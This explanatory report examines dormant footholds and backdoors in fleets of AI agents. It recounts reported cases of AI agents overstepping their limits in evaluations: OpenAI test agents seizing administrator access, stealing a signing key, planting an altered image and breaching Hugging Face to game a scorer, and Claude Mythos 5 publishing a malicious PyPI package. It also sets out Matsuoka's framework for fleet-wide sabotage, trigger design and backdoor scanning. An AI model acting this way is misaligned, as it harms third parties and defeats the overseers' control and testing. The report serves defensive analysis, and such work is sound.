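The closest comparison is Conficker, whose infected machines contacted a rendezvous point and waited for instructions. An enrolled agent is in much the same position if its owner does not know about the network, since the network's operator can decide later what to ask of it. If the owner knows what the operator can order and has agreed to it, the arrangement is better described as an exposure, and the main question is how much authority the agent has. Agreeing to one kind of job would not mean agreeing to every later job. Enrolment alone therefore proves that a channel persists, but not that its operator is malicious or is waiting to use it for harm.

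### Grading the cases

| Case | Known reach | Activated? | Who found or revealed it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Not disclosed | No, because of a syntax error | Outside researchers | Malicious placement |
| 157 public skills | Not measured | Yes, in test containers | Liu and colleagues | Malicious placement, with conditional triggers in some skills |
| Paperclip look-alikes | 1.7 million installations counted; number of victims unknown | Yes, in Zenity Labs' tests | Zenity Labs | All three, though part of the delay came before the content was harmful |
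| Air Security's skill | About 26,000 agents, by the company's own count | Yes, with a harmless script | Air Security | Persistence and delayed activation |
| The letssendit skill | Unknown | Unit 42 describes agents pooling funds | Unit 42 | A standing channel used for a fraudulent scheme |

Matsuoka proposes grading the evidence for each stage of an attack separately. A laboratory demonstration of one stage and a real incident involving another do not show that an attack with both stages has occurred. Amazon Q had a destructive instruction but no working activation. Air Security had thousands of activations, but its purpose was not harmful. Together, the two cases do not show that someone has already destroyed data across a fleet on command.

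The Paperclip case comes closest to a complete sequence, but its purpose was theft and the attacker waited only six days before adding the harmful guide. Nobody has reported an intruder holding a foothold in agent software for years, as Volt Typhoon did in American utilities. One reason may be that a credential thief gains little by waiting once enough people have installed the skill. Skills are also so new that the oldest possible foothold in one would be only about 14 months old in December 2026. A patient intruder's skill would also be among the hardest to find with a one-minute test or a scan at installation.

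## Can AI agents leave footholds without any human attacker?

People deliberately planted or stole all the footholds described so far. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were trying to pass a test left stolen key material, administrator accounts and altered software on the company's own systems, although nobody had asked them to.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", secret data that the program protects. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that its public products use to block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many of the agents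 shared one credential for it.

Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. The models rarely gave up. A stuck agent would look for another way to pass, and Artifactory was one of the few things it could reach.

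Agents had been leaving files in Artifactory since April. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's Eric Wallace said in IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) that once one model finds a way in, it can "leave the door open for other agents".

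### The first footholds and the clean-up

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and used it to create an account that would outlast their runs. The main text of OpenAI's report mentions one account, but its timeline lists two, created nine minutes apart. That night the agents also downloaded a plugin, an add-on that let them run commands on the server. The first confirmed use of a plugin came a little over two days later, on 29 June. The plugin may have been dormant until then, but OpenAI does not say whether agents had used one earlier.

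On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Staff investigating the outage on 5 July found the unauthorised account, the plugins and several changed settings. The account had gone undetected for about nine days. A single agent with the same access might have kept the account for much longer if it had put little load on the server.

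OpenAI took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had rebuilt the server with an empty message board, withdrawn the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had allowed administrator access. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

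Agents reached the internet again through Artifactory just after midnight on 8 July. Later that day they set up a new message board by a different method, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. The clean-up had dealt with the host software, the stored messages and the credentials, but Artifactory had other flaws that nobody knew about yet.

The clean-up also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained the main one, an internal research model, while the earlier message board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning from training, it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. This habit made the agents more likely to create new footholds on a clean server, though it is not itself a foothold because it gives no access.

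### How many agents took part, and who has checked

The best independent evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. About 95% of the attacking agents used the internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

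Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, stole credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also installed a control program that checked for new commands every five seconds. This resembles a botnet, but the agents used it almost immediately. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert.

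The independent study covers only part of this history. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues read date from 7 July or later. They also read one record from 26 June, written by the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access. The study did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or set out to check the claims in OpenAI's report. Most of what is known about the accounts, and everything known about the events of 19 July, therefore comes from OpenAI, though the company says outside advisers validated its key findings.

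### A trusted image that waited for a restart

A container image is a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run. A computer can start any number of fresh containers from it. Artifactory cached these images so that OpenAI's systems did not have to download them each time.

Starting on 9 July, one agent run tried to replace a trusted image in this cache with an altered version under the same name, and it succeeded. The image was for the kind of program the agents had to attack. The agent was trying to make its own target start from the altered version, which would let it take control of the target and pass the test.

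OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ever fetched or ran the altered image. If a system had created or restarted a target, the target could have received the image and run it automatically. That would have been a routine event, giving whoever caused it no reason to suspect anything. The image is the closest thing the agents left behind to a dormant capability in the strict sense, because it was in place and apparently never ran.

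It is less certain that the altered image would have worked. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the agents' wider effort to replace their targets, thought the plan might have been unfounded because the targets might never have loaded from that cache. OpenAI thought a restart could have activated the image, and its view probably deserves more weight because it knows its own systems better. Neither account describes a test of whether the image would have worked.

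Some agents maintained the altered images they had placed. One agent saw that its team's image had disappeared from the cache and that the agent responsible for it was not answering. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded a backup. Volt Typhoon did similar maintenance when it repeatedly stole passwords. Other agents tried to crash their own targets to force a restart, even though a failure would almost certainly mean losing their task. The researchers never saw this succeed.

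### The key that a different model found

On 13 July, agents broke into the rebuilt Artifactory server and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. The key is more useful to an intruder than a password because whoever has it can make new credentials at will.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found signing-key material that earlier activity, presumably this theft, had left in the cache. They could read it without logging in, and what they needed to decrypt and use it was stored with it. They made themselves a new administrator credential, and Artifactory accepted it. These agents used a different internal model, which OpenAI says belonged to the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

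This shows that a foothold does not have to be planned. The key material allowed later unauthorised use regardless of what the earlier agents intended. Matsuoka pointed out that one person may plant an implant and a stranger may activate it. Here the first agents had not built in a trigger, and anyone who found the material and understood what it was could use it.

"Unplanned" needs qualification, because agents in this incident often left tools and credentials for others on purpose. OpenAI does not explain why the key material was in the cache, so the earlier agents may have stored it there for their peers. But they could hardly have foreseen that a different model would use it six days later in another test.

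A leftover is also more likely to matter when many agents search the same storage, just as repeated attempts make a weak backdoor more likely to work. If each of 20,000 later agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding and using it, the chance that at least one did so would be about 86%. These numbers are illustrative, and copies of one model don't search independently, since they tend to have the same ideas. Still, a large fleet may find something that a single intruder would probably miss, and the first agent to find it can tell the rest.

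An agent with the signing key could make new credentials without keeping any code running on the server, so a scan might find no implant. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but deleting accounts does not stop someone with a working signing key from making more credentials. OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment.

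### Were the agents pre-positioning?

Several of the agents' actions look like the pre-positioning that US agencies attribute to Volt Typhoon. On 9 July they obtained access tokens valid for a year, far longer than any of their runs would last, though OpenAI does not say whether the agents chose that period. On 13 July they had the attack on Artifactory ready by 03:06, explicitly held it until other agents gave a signal, and carried it out at 08:46.

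Some agents also left "trip-wires" in their own containers, which were scripts that would send information to the message board when the test's automated scorer checked the flag. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the script would act only after the run was over. Most attempts failed, but a few worked, and one revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

| What the agents left | What it was waiting for | What it was for | What happened |
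|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account and plugins, 26 June | No known condition | Control of Artifactory | First confirmed use of a plugin on 29 June |
| Altered image, from 9 July | The creation or restart of a target | Making a task easy to pass | No evidence that it ever ran |
| Trip-wires, from 9 July | The scorer's check | Learning how the scorer worked | A few sent information back |
| Attack on Artifactory, 13 July | A signal from other agents | Administrator access | Carried out within six hours |
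| Key material, found on 19 July | Nothing that anyone is known to have planned | Not explained | A different model's agents used it |

OpenAI takes the other view, that the footholds were a side effect of the agents' pursuit of a test score. It describes the models' actions as "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluations. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the independent findings mostly support it.

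Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives: 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The last figure best supports the pre-positioning reading, because it suggests that many agents wanted access that might be useful later. But the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the sample doesn't show why other agents created the administrator account on 26 June.

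The agents' interest in the scorer is hard to explain if they wanted lasting control. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they continued because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. No such check existed, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail" the agents thought about the scorer.

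The agents also behaved very differently from Volt Typhoon, which selectively deleted logs and did little once it had working passwords. The agents generated enough traffic to bring down a server. They often tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found that they rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people.

The by-product reading therefore seems better supported, but not all the footholds were accidental. Agents prepared access in advance and deliberately waited, usually for hours or days, as a step towards passing the test. There is no evidence that they planned anything beyond it. This is awkward for defenders because an agent may leave footholds wherever it got stuck, whereas a human intruder tends to leave them where there is a reason to come back. There may also be no record of the agent's footholds.

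The incident is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack software and had given them reduced safeguards and long budgets. In preliminary tests on the same evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its public products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

### A harmful package that ran at once

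OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found a case with almost no dormant period. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the company's documents, the model found an instruction to install a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public Python package registry.

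The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic discovered what had happened only when it reviewed old test records in late July.

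Unlike the altered image at OpenAI, this code acted as soon as someone installed it. The stolen credentials were a foothold, but the model used them during the same run. If PyPI had not removed the package, it could have stayed online after the run ended and kept infecting whoever installed it, perhaps with nobody left to collect what it stole. Nothing stayed dormant partly because of the registry's defences, whereas OpenAI's cache had kept the stolen key material available until other agents found it.

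In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the registry was part of a simulation, but it revised this account in September. When its researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attack to recklessness and to biased reasoning about the evidence. It found no coordination with other agents, no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. The revision is also a reason to be cautious about motive in the OpenAI case, where much of the evidence comes from what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

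*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents in a British government test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The accounts around Jia Tan had put similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils. If a maintainer accepts such code, it can remain in the project long after the agent's run has ended and reach everyone who installs the next release.

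## What must hold for dormant footholds to harm a whole fleet?

Several of the footholds found so far did no damage because another condition for harm was missing. The destructive instruction in Amazon Q could not run, and apparently no system ever started OpenAI's altered image. Matsuoka sets out the conditions needed for one dormant instruction to destroy data across a fleet. He calls this "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* order that turns an army with hidden implants against its own commanders.

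### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka's example is again the organisation that uses the same coding agent throughout. A popular skill or a shared memory record contains a hidden rule: when a certain combination of details appears, the agent must delete every code repository, file store and backup it can reach. The agents behave normally for months, then read a routine-looking email about a technical fault that contains the combination.

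Six conditions must all hold before this causes lasting harm:

- a harmful rule is present in the agent ($I$)
- the rule survives until it is needed ($D$)
- something triggers it ($T$)
- the agent has the authority to take the harmful action ($A$)
- a valuable target is within reach of that authority ($W$)
- detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage ($U$)

$A$ and $W$ are separate because an agent may be allowed to delete files only in a temporary folder that nobody would miss. $U$ concerns the size of the loss. Good recovery can stop the loss from becoming permanent or fleet-wide, though it does not undo the first deletion.

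All six conditions could hold on a single laptop, so to harm a fleet, the attack must also reach many agents. Matsuoka describes three routes. In a shared release, many agents install the same model, skill or update with the rule already in it, and someone later sends the trigger. In later seeding, the agents start clean but pick up the rule from shared memory, documents or settings before the trigger arrives. In agent-to-agent spread, an infected agent passes the rule or its trigger to others.

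Let $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$ mean that the release, the seeding and the spread between agents reach enough of the fleet, and let $R_T$ mean the same for the trigger. With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", fleet-wide harm requires

$$
I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U\wedge\big[(R_I\wedge R_T)\vee(R_S\wedge R_T)\vee R_P\big]
$$

How many agents an attack must reach depends on how much harm is in question, but reaching one would not count. A shared release and a widely sent trigger are enough to make a fleet fail all at once, even if no agent ever sends a message to another.

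### What a defender has to block

A cut set is a group of conditions that stops every path when a defender blocks all of them. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a path. Each of the six conditions is a minimal cut set by itself, because every path needs it. A defender who can't be sure of blocking any of the six has to block the routes instead, and there are two ways to do that:

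- block the trigger from reaching the fleet, and block spread between agents ($R_T$ and $R_P$)
- block bad releases, later seeding and spread between agents ($R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$)

An organisation that only scans releases blocks $R_I$ at best. Its agents can still pick up a rule after installation, from a shared document or an infected agent. Filtering prompts alone is also not enough, because even a perfect filter on incoming email would not stop agents from infecting one another through shared files and skills. Real filters are far from perfect. Matsuoka cites Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve defences against prompt injection and similar tricks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

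Some triggers don't have to spread from agent to agent. The SilentCall models described earlier act when a certain year arrives, so message filters can't stop the trigger. For a trigger like that, $R_T$ holds automatically wherever the harness supplies the date. A defender would then have to block all three routes or one of the six basic conditions.

### The same rule in four deployments

Matsuoka applies the framework to four deployments. The table shows what a hidden deletion rule could still do in each.

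| Deployment | Assumed set-up | What the rule could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local computer | No tools, credentials, network access of its own or memory between sessions | Produce misleading text or get a person to disclose something |
| Isolated agent with tools | A sandbox with a writable workspace, fixed start-up instructions, no outgoing traffic or messages to other agents, and a saved copy to restore | Destroy the workspace until someone restores it |
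| Networked fleet with shared memory | Broad tools, common credentials, changeable extensions and no independent means of recovery | Destroy data across the fleet and reinfect repaired agents |
| Hardened networked fleet | Signed releases, checks on memory writes and messages, minimal permissions, and backups and logs that agents cannot alter | Make an individual agent misbehave, without fleet-wide damage |

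The rule is present in all four cases and equally well hidden in each. In the chat-only model, it has no authority and no target. In the isolated agent, it has both, but only inside a disposable workspace. In the ordinary networked fleet, all three routes are open. The hardened fleet is still networked, so it can presumably do much of the same work, but outside controls block each route at two or more points.

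These are thought experiments in which Matsuoka assumes the protections work. The isolated-agent case has some experimental support, since a sandbox stopped every full infection in the AgentWorm tests. A deployment can also change category, for instance when a company gives tools to its chat-only model.

### When spread between agents keeps itself going

If agents infect one another, the outcome depends on how many new infections each one causes. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number, and an outbreak tends to die out when it is below 1. A single average can mislead in a mixed fleet, as Matsuoka shows with two types of agent. Networked agents can write to shared storage and send messages. More isolated agents cannot, but they use some of the files that networked agents produce. He invented the numbers for illustration:

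$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.40\\ 0.55 & 0.45\end{pmatrix}
$$

The top row means that one infected networked agent infects, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. The bottom row gives the corresponding averages for an infected isolated agent. Neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, because each infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own type (0.75 for networked agents and 0.45 for isolated ones).

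Together, the two types of agent can sustain an infection. Each newly infected isolated agent starts a chain that averages $1/(1-0.45)\approx1.82$ isolated agents, including itself, and each of those infects 0.55 networked agents. Spread through isolated agents therefore adds $0.40\times1.82\times0.55\approx0.40$ networked agents to the original 0.75, making 1.15 in all. Growth per generation across both types, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, is 1.092, although a team that tested each type separately would have declared both safe. Matsuoka then assumes that isolating messages, fixing start-up instructions and removing infections faster would lower all four entries, which reduces growth per generation to 0.381.

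Other researchers have started to replace invented inputs with measured ones, though none of the figures below comes from a fleet in ordinary use. In the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents caused most of the spread, and the top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. If real fleets are similar, isolating the best-connected agents may help more than slightly improving protection for every agent. Zhang and colleagues used reproduction numbers between 2.00 and 4.20 in their AgentWorm projection, but these rest partly on assumed contacts between agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix for fleets that mix model families. It cautions that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster, whereas the simple calculation treats infections as independent.

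### Limiting the damage from a foothold nobody has found

The most useful practical point in the framework is that a defender can block $A$, $W$ or $U$ without knowing the hidden rule. Blocking $I$, $D$ or $T$ requires finding the rule or guessing a good deal about it.

The first condition to consider is the agent's authority to act. Matsuoka recommends a tool broker, a program outside the model that receives every action the agent proposes and allows or refuses it under fixed rules about the operation, destination, amount and rate. The broker can refuse to delete a folder without working out why the agent proposed it. A list of permissions in the agent's own instructions is no substitute, because a compromised agent would interpret the list itself.

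Taking a permission away can only shrink what a compromised agent can do, but this holds only if every action passes through the broker, including shell commands, background tasks, automatic retries and changes to settings. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through a package store they were allowed to use.

Separate credentials limit which targets a compromised agent can reach. An agent that reads email from strangers should not inherit the permissions of the agent that acts on that email, and no agent should have unrestricted access to both secrets and the outside world. Ordinary agents should never hold the credentials for backups, because an agent that deletes the data could then delete the backups too.

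For recovery, Matsuoka wants at least one backup offline or under separate administration, and retention rules that agents cannot use to make old copies expire. A backup made during the months when the planted rule was dormant may contain that rule, so restoring everything could bring the attack back. Staff can restore the company's data from such a copy, but they should rebuild the agents' persistent state separately and stop other agents from copying the rule back in.

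Backups also don't help against theft, because restoring data doesn't make a leaked secret private again. The defender has to counter a foothold meant for stealing mainly by limiting what agents can read and where they can send it.

Limits set for each agent can be weaker than they look. Suppose a broker lets each of $N$ agents delete $r$ files an hour, and staff need $t$ hours to notice and stop them. The loss $L$ is then bounded by

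$$
L\le N\,r\,t
$$

Suppose each of 1,000 agents can delete up to 10 files an hour. In two hours, the fleet could lose 20,000 files, although no agent would have deleted more than 20. Agents that fail independently would rarely come near that total, but a shared dormant rule could make them all reach their limits at the same time. A cap on the fleet's total deletions would be safer than a limit on each agent.

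### What the limits cost in completed tasks

An agent with fewer permissions may also finish less of its work. Researchers have measured this for CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. The other reads untrusted material, such as web pages, but cannot use tools. Planted text can therefore affect the content the agent handles but cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL can also restrict which data goes into each tool.

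Matsuoka reports that in CaMeL's original evaluation, agents completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, the paper's extension of CaMeL.

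| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that this loss tends to shrink as models improve. The trend is loose, though, because Fable 5 lost 21 points and GPT-5.5 only 5. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing any data. If a database lacked the requested dates, for example, the agent could not add a step to handle the gap.

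The extension, multi-CaMeL, was necessary because protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. In one test, three agents, all using CaMeL, had to look up job applicants in a database and send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database reached the last agent inside a request from the agent above it. The last agent therefore treated the instruction as part of its orders and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL sends such material through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL.

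Multi-CaMeL covers only fleets arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. It leaves shared memory and messages between peers, which matter most in Matsuoka's networked fleet, to later work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible approach. A language model lists the permitted tools and arguments for the user's task and revises the list as the work goes on, while ordinary code checks each action against it. A logic solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules is stricter than another, checks each revision. Stricter rules take effect at once, and looser ones need approval. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on completed tasks, even when the system approved all looser rules automatically. Only 6% of revisions loosened the rules, so asking a person to approve them would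 have taken little work.

AgentDojo may overstate how well both designs work, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require this, involving shopping, code repositories and daily errands. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested. Progent completed between 3% and 25%, compared with 10% to 60% for agents with no defence. In long tasks, Progent's rules eventually blocked almost every useful tool. Newer models than these four might write better rules, but they would not remove CaMeL's basic restriction.

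Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that general-purpose agents must be able to change both their plans and their permissions as they work, but untrusted text can then influence those changes. They consider Progent's revisions vulnerable to text written specifically to mislead the model that makes them. Progent's approval step helps only if someone refuses the bad request. The AgentDojo figures come from fixed attacks not adapted to the defence.

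These designs address planted text, and their results do not carry over directly to a backdoor in the model's weights. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the model. A backdoored model that wrote the permissions for its own work could presumably grant itself broad ones. Rules written by people would avoid this, and Progent supports them. Even so, no permission system can stop a harmful action that the task requires permission for, such as deleting backups when the agent's job is to delete old ones.

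How much a fixed plan limits an agent therefore depends on its work. A fixed plan may suit an agent that processes invoices in the same way every day, but coding and administration agents have to improvise, and are also likely to have the most authority. For them, separate credentials and protected backups seem a better trade-off, because the agents can still change their plans. The main burdens are probably extra administration and storage, although none of these studies measured them.

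### How far the framework can be trusted

Matsuoka's paper is a single-author preprint with no new experiments. These limitations matter more for the formula than for the cut sets, which follow from it by simple logic that any reader can check. If the formula omits a route, the list of cut sets is incomplete.

Stolen credentials, such as the signing key that OpenAI's agents found, are one such gap, because they work without a planted rule or a trigger. If a stolen key gives access to the broker or the backup system, the thief can remove the controls meant to limit the damage. Volt Typhoon's interest in management platforms suggests that capable intruders already look for this kind of access.

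Although stated as yes-or-no, the conditions can also be partly met. A filter that stops 99% of triggers in a fleet of 10,000 agents still lets 100 act. Whether the attack counts as blocked depends on the harm those agents can do. A company might tolerate losing 100 laptops but could be ruined by losing 100 cloud administration accounts.

The framework also gives no probability for the whole chain. Matsuoka declines to multiply success rates from different studies because their tests are not comparable. Multiplying them would also treat the conditions as independent, which could make the result too low. An operator who gives agents broad permissions may well also neglect backups, in which case $A$, $W$ and $U$ would tend to hold together.

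Matsuoka grades the evidence for each link in the chain separately. A is for a controlled experiment, B for a weakness seen in a real product without proof of malice, C for a confirmed incident or malicious artefact, and D for conjecture. The complete chain earns a C only when one real incident has passed through every link. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm found in November 2025, does not meet that standard. It compromised 796 JavaScript packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total, and it carried code to wipe the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. It combined rapid spread with a destructive payload, but it was ordinary malware and needed no language model to spread.

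By the same rule, the lack of a complete case does not prove that the chain cannot work. According to Matsuoka, fleet-wide harm would count against the framework if it happened while all the outside controls were working as claimed. He proposes testing for this by making one control absolute, for instance by leaving the agents nothing they can write to, and then seeing whether capable models can regain the missing ability by combining their remaining tools.

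## Can testing reveal a dormant behaviour before it is triggered?

Limits on an agent's authority work even if nobody finds the hidden rule, but they can keep the agent from completing some tasks, and they cannot stop every harmful action. A defender who found the rule before its trigger arrived could reject the model or try to repair it. Defenders usually look for such a rule by giving the agent many tasks and checking whether it does anything harmful.

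### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a single failure. Assume that the tests are independent of one another and resemble what users will ask for. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

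$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

For 10,000 tests, that is about 0.03%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites versions of the method from 1934 and 1983.

In a fleet that handles 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 failures a day. This is the volume of work multiplied by the failure rate, which is how *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures for language models in heavy use. Given the clean result, 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests, as many tasks as the fleet handles in three days.

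Clean test results are much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, compares how likely a clean result is for two models, one of which fails half as often as the other. With 520 test prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, so the same 520 prompts barely distinguish the two models.

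Published results often do not meet the assumption of independent tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in AI developers' reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, tasks had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. Such numbers do not fit directly into the formula above. A 0% reported without the number of tests may also be a small failure rate rounded down.

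### Why the bound fails against an adversary

The calculation assumes that failures are accidents that occur about as often in testing as in use. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to produce. If each test contains the trigger with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ tests contains it is $1-(1-q)^n$.

A model might misbehave only when it reads one particular eight-digit customer number. There are 100 million possible numbers, so 10,000 tests with random ones would have a one in 10,000 chance of including it. The developer would almost certainly see no failures and correctly conclude that the model fails in under 0.03% of tasks like those in the test. After release, the attacker could put the number in every message sent to the fleet. The developer's bound would not cover those messages, because it is an average over inputs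 like the test's, and the model might fail on nearly all of them.

With a date trigger, as in the SilentCall models, tests that use today's date cannot activate the behaviour until the trigger date arrives, and from then on every task contains the trigger. A tester can set the clock forward, but only after thinking of dates as a possible trigger. Testers would also have to think of languages, tool names, permissions and combinations of topics before they could test for them. As Matsuoka points out, standard benchmarks sample common tasks, so they almost always exercise the normal policy rather than the hidden one.

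More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. Testers estimate the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of failure, and they stop when a cautious upper limit on that chance falls below a chosen threshold. This is useful for ordinary faults, but the guarantee holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who supplies different inputs after release.

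Kaur's analysis suggests that using tests that give different results for safe and unsafe models is better than simply running more tests. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single clean result from it is worth as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that look for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor inside the model, where it may leave traces even when its trigger is absent.

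### Three goals that people confuse

"Backdoor detection" can mean finding out that a model has a hidden behaviour, finding the trigger, or noticing when the behaviour starts. These goals help a defender in different ways, and Matsuoka warns that treating them as one leads to misleading claims.

A company that knows a model has a hidden behaviour can reject the model without learning what the behaviour is. If it also knows the trigger, it can check whether further training has removed the backdoor or only suppressed it, which the unsuspecting developers discussed earlier could not do. A program that detects the behaviour as it starts may be able to block the action in time, but it cannot reveal the backdoor while it is dormant.

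### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a method for scanning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft's paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes the method, which defenders can use without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to AI News, it relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of text it may have memorised, which can include poisoned examples. It then looks for strings that recur in those fragments and tests them as possible triggers. A string is more suspicious if it produces unusual outputs and an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text. This requires running the model but not retraining it.

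Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, which is harder because the harmful output varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

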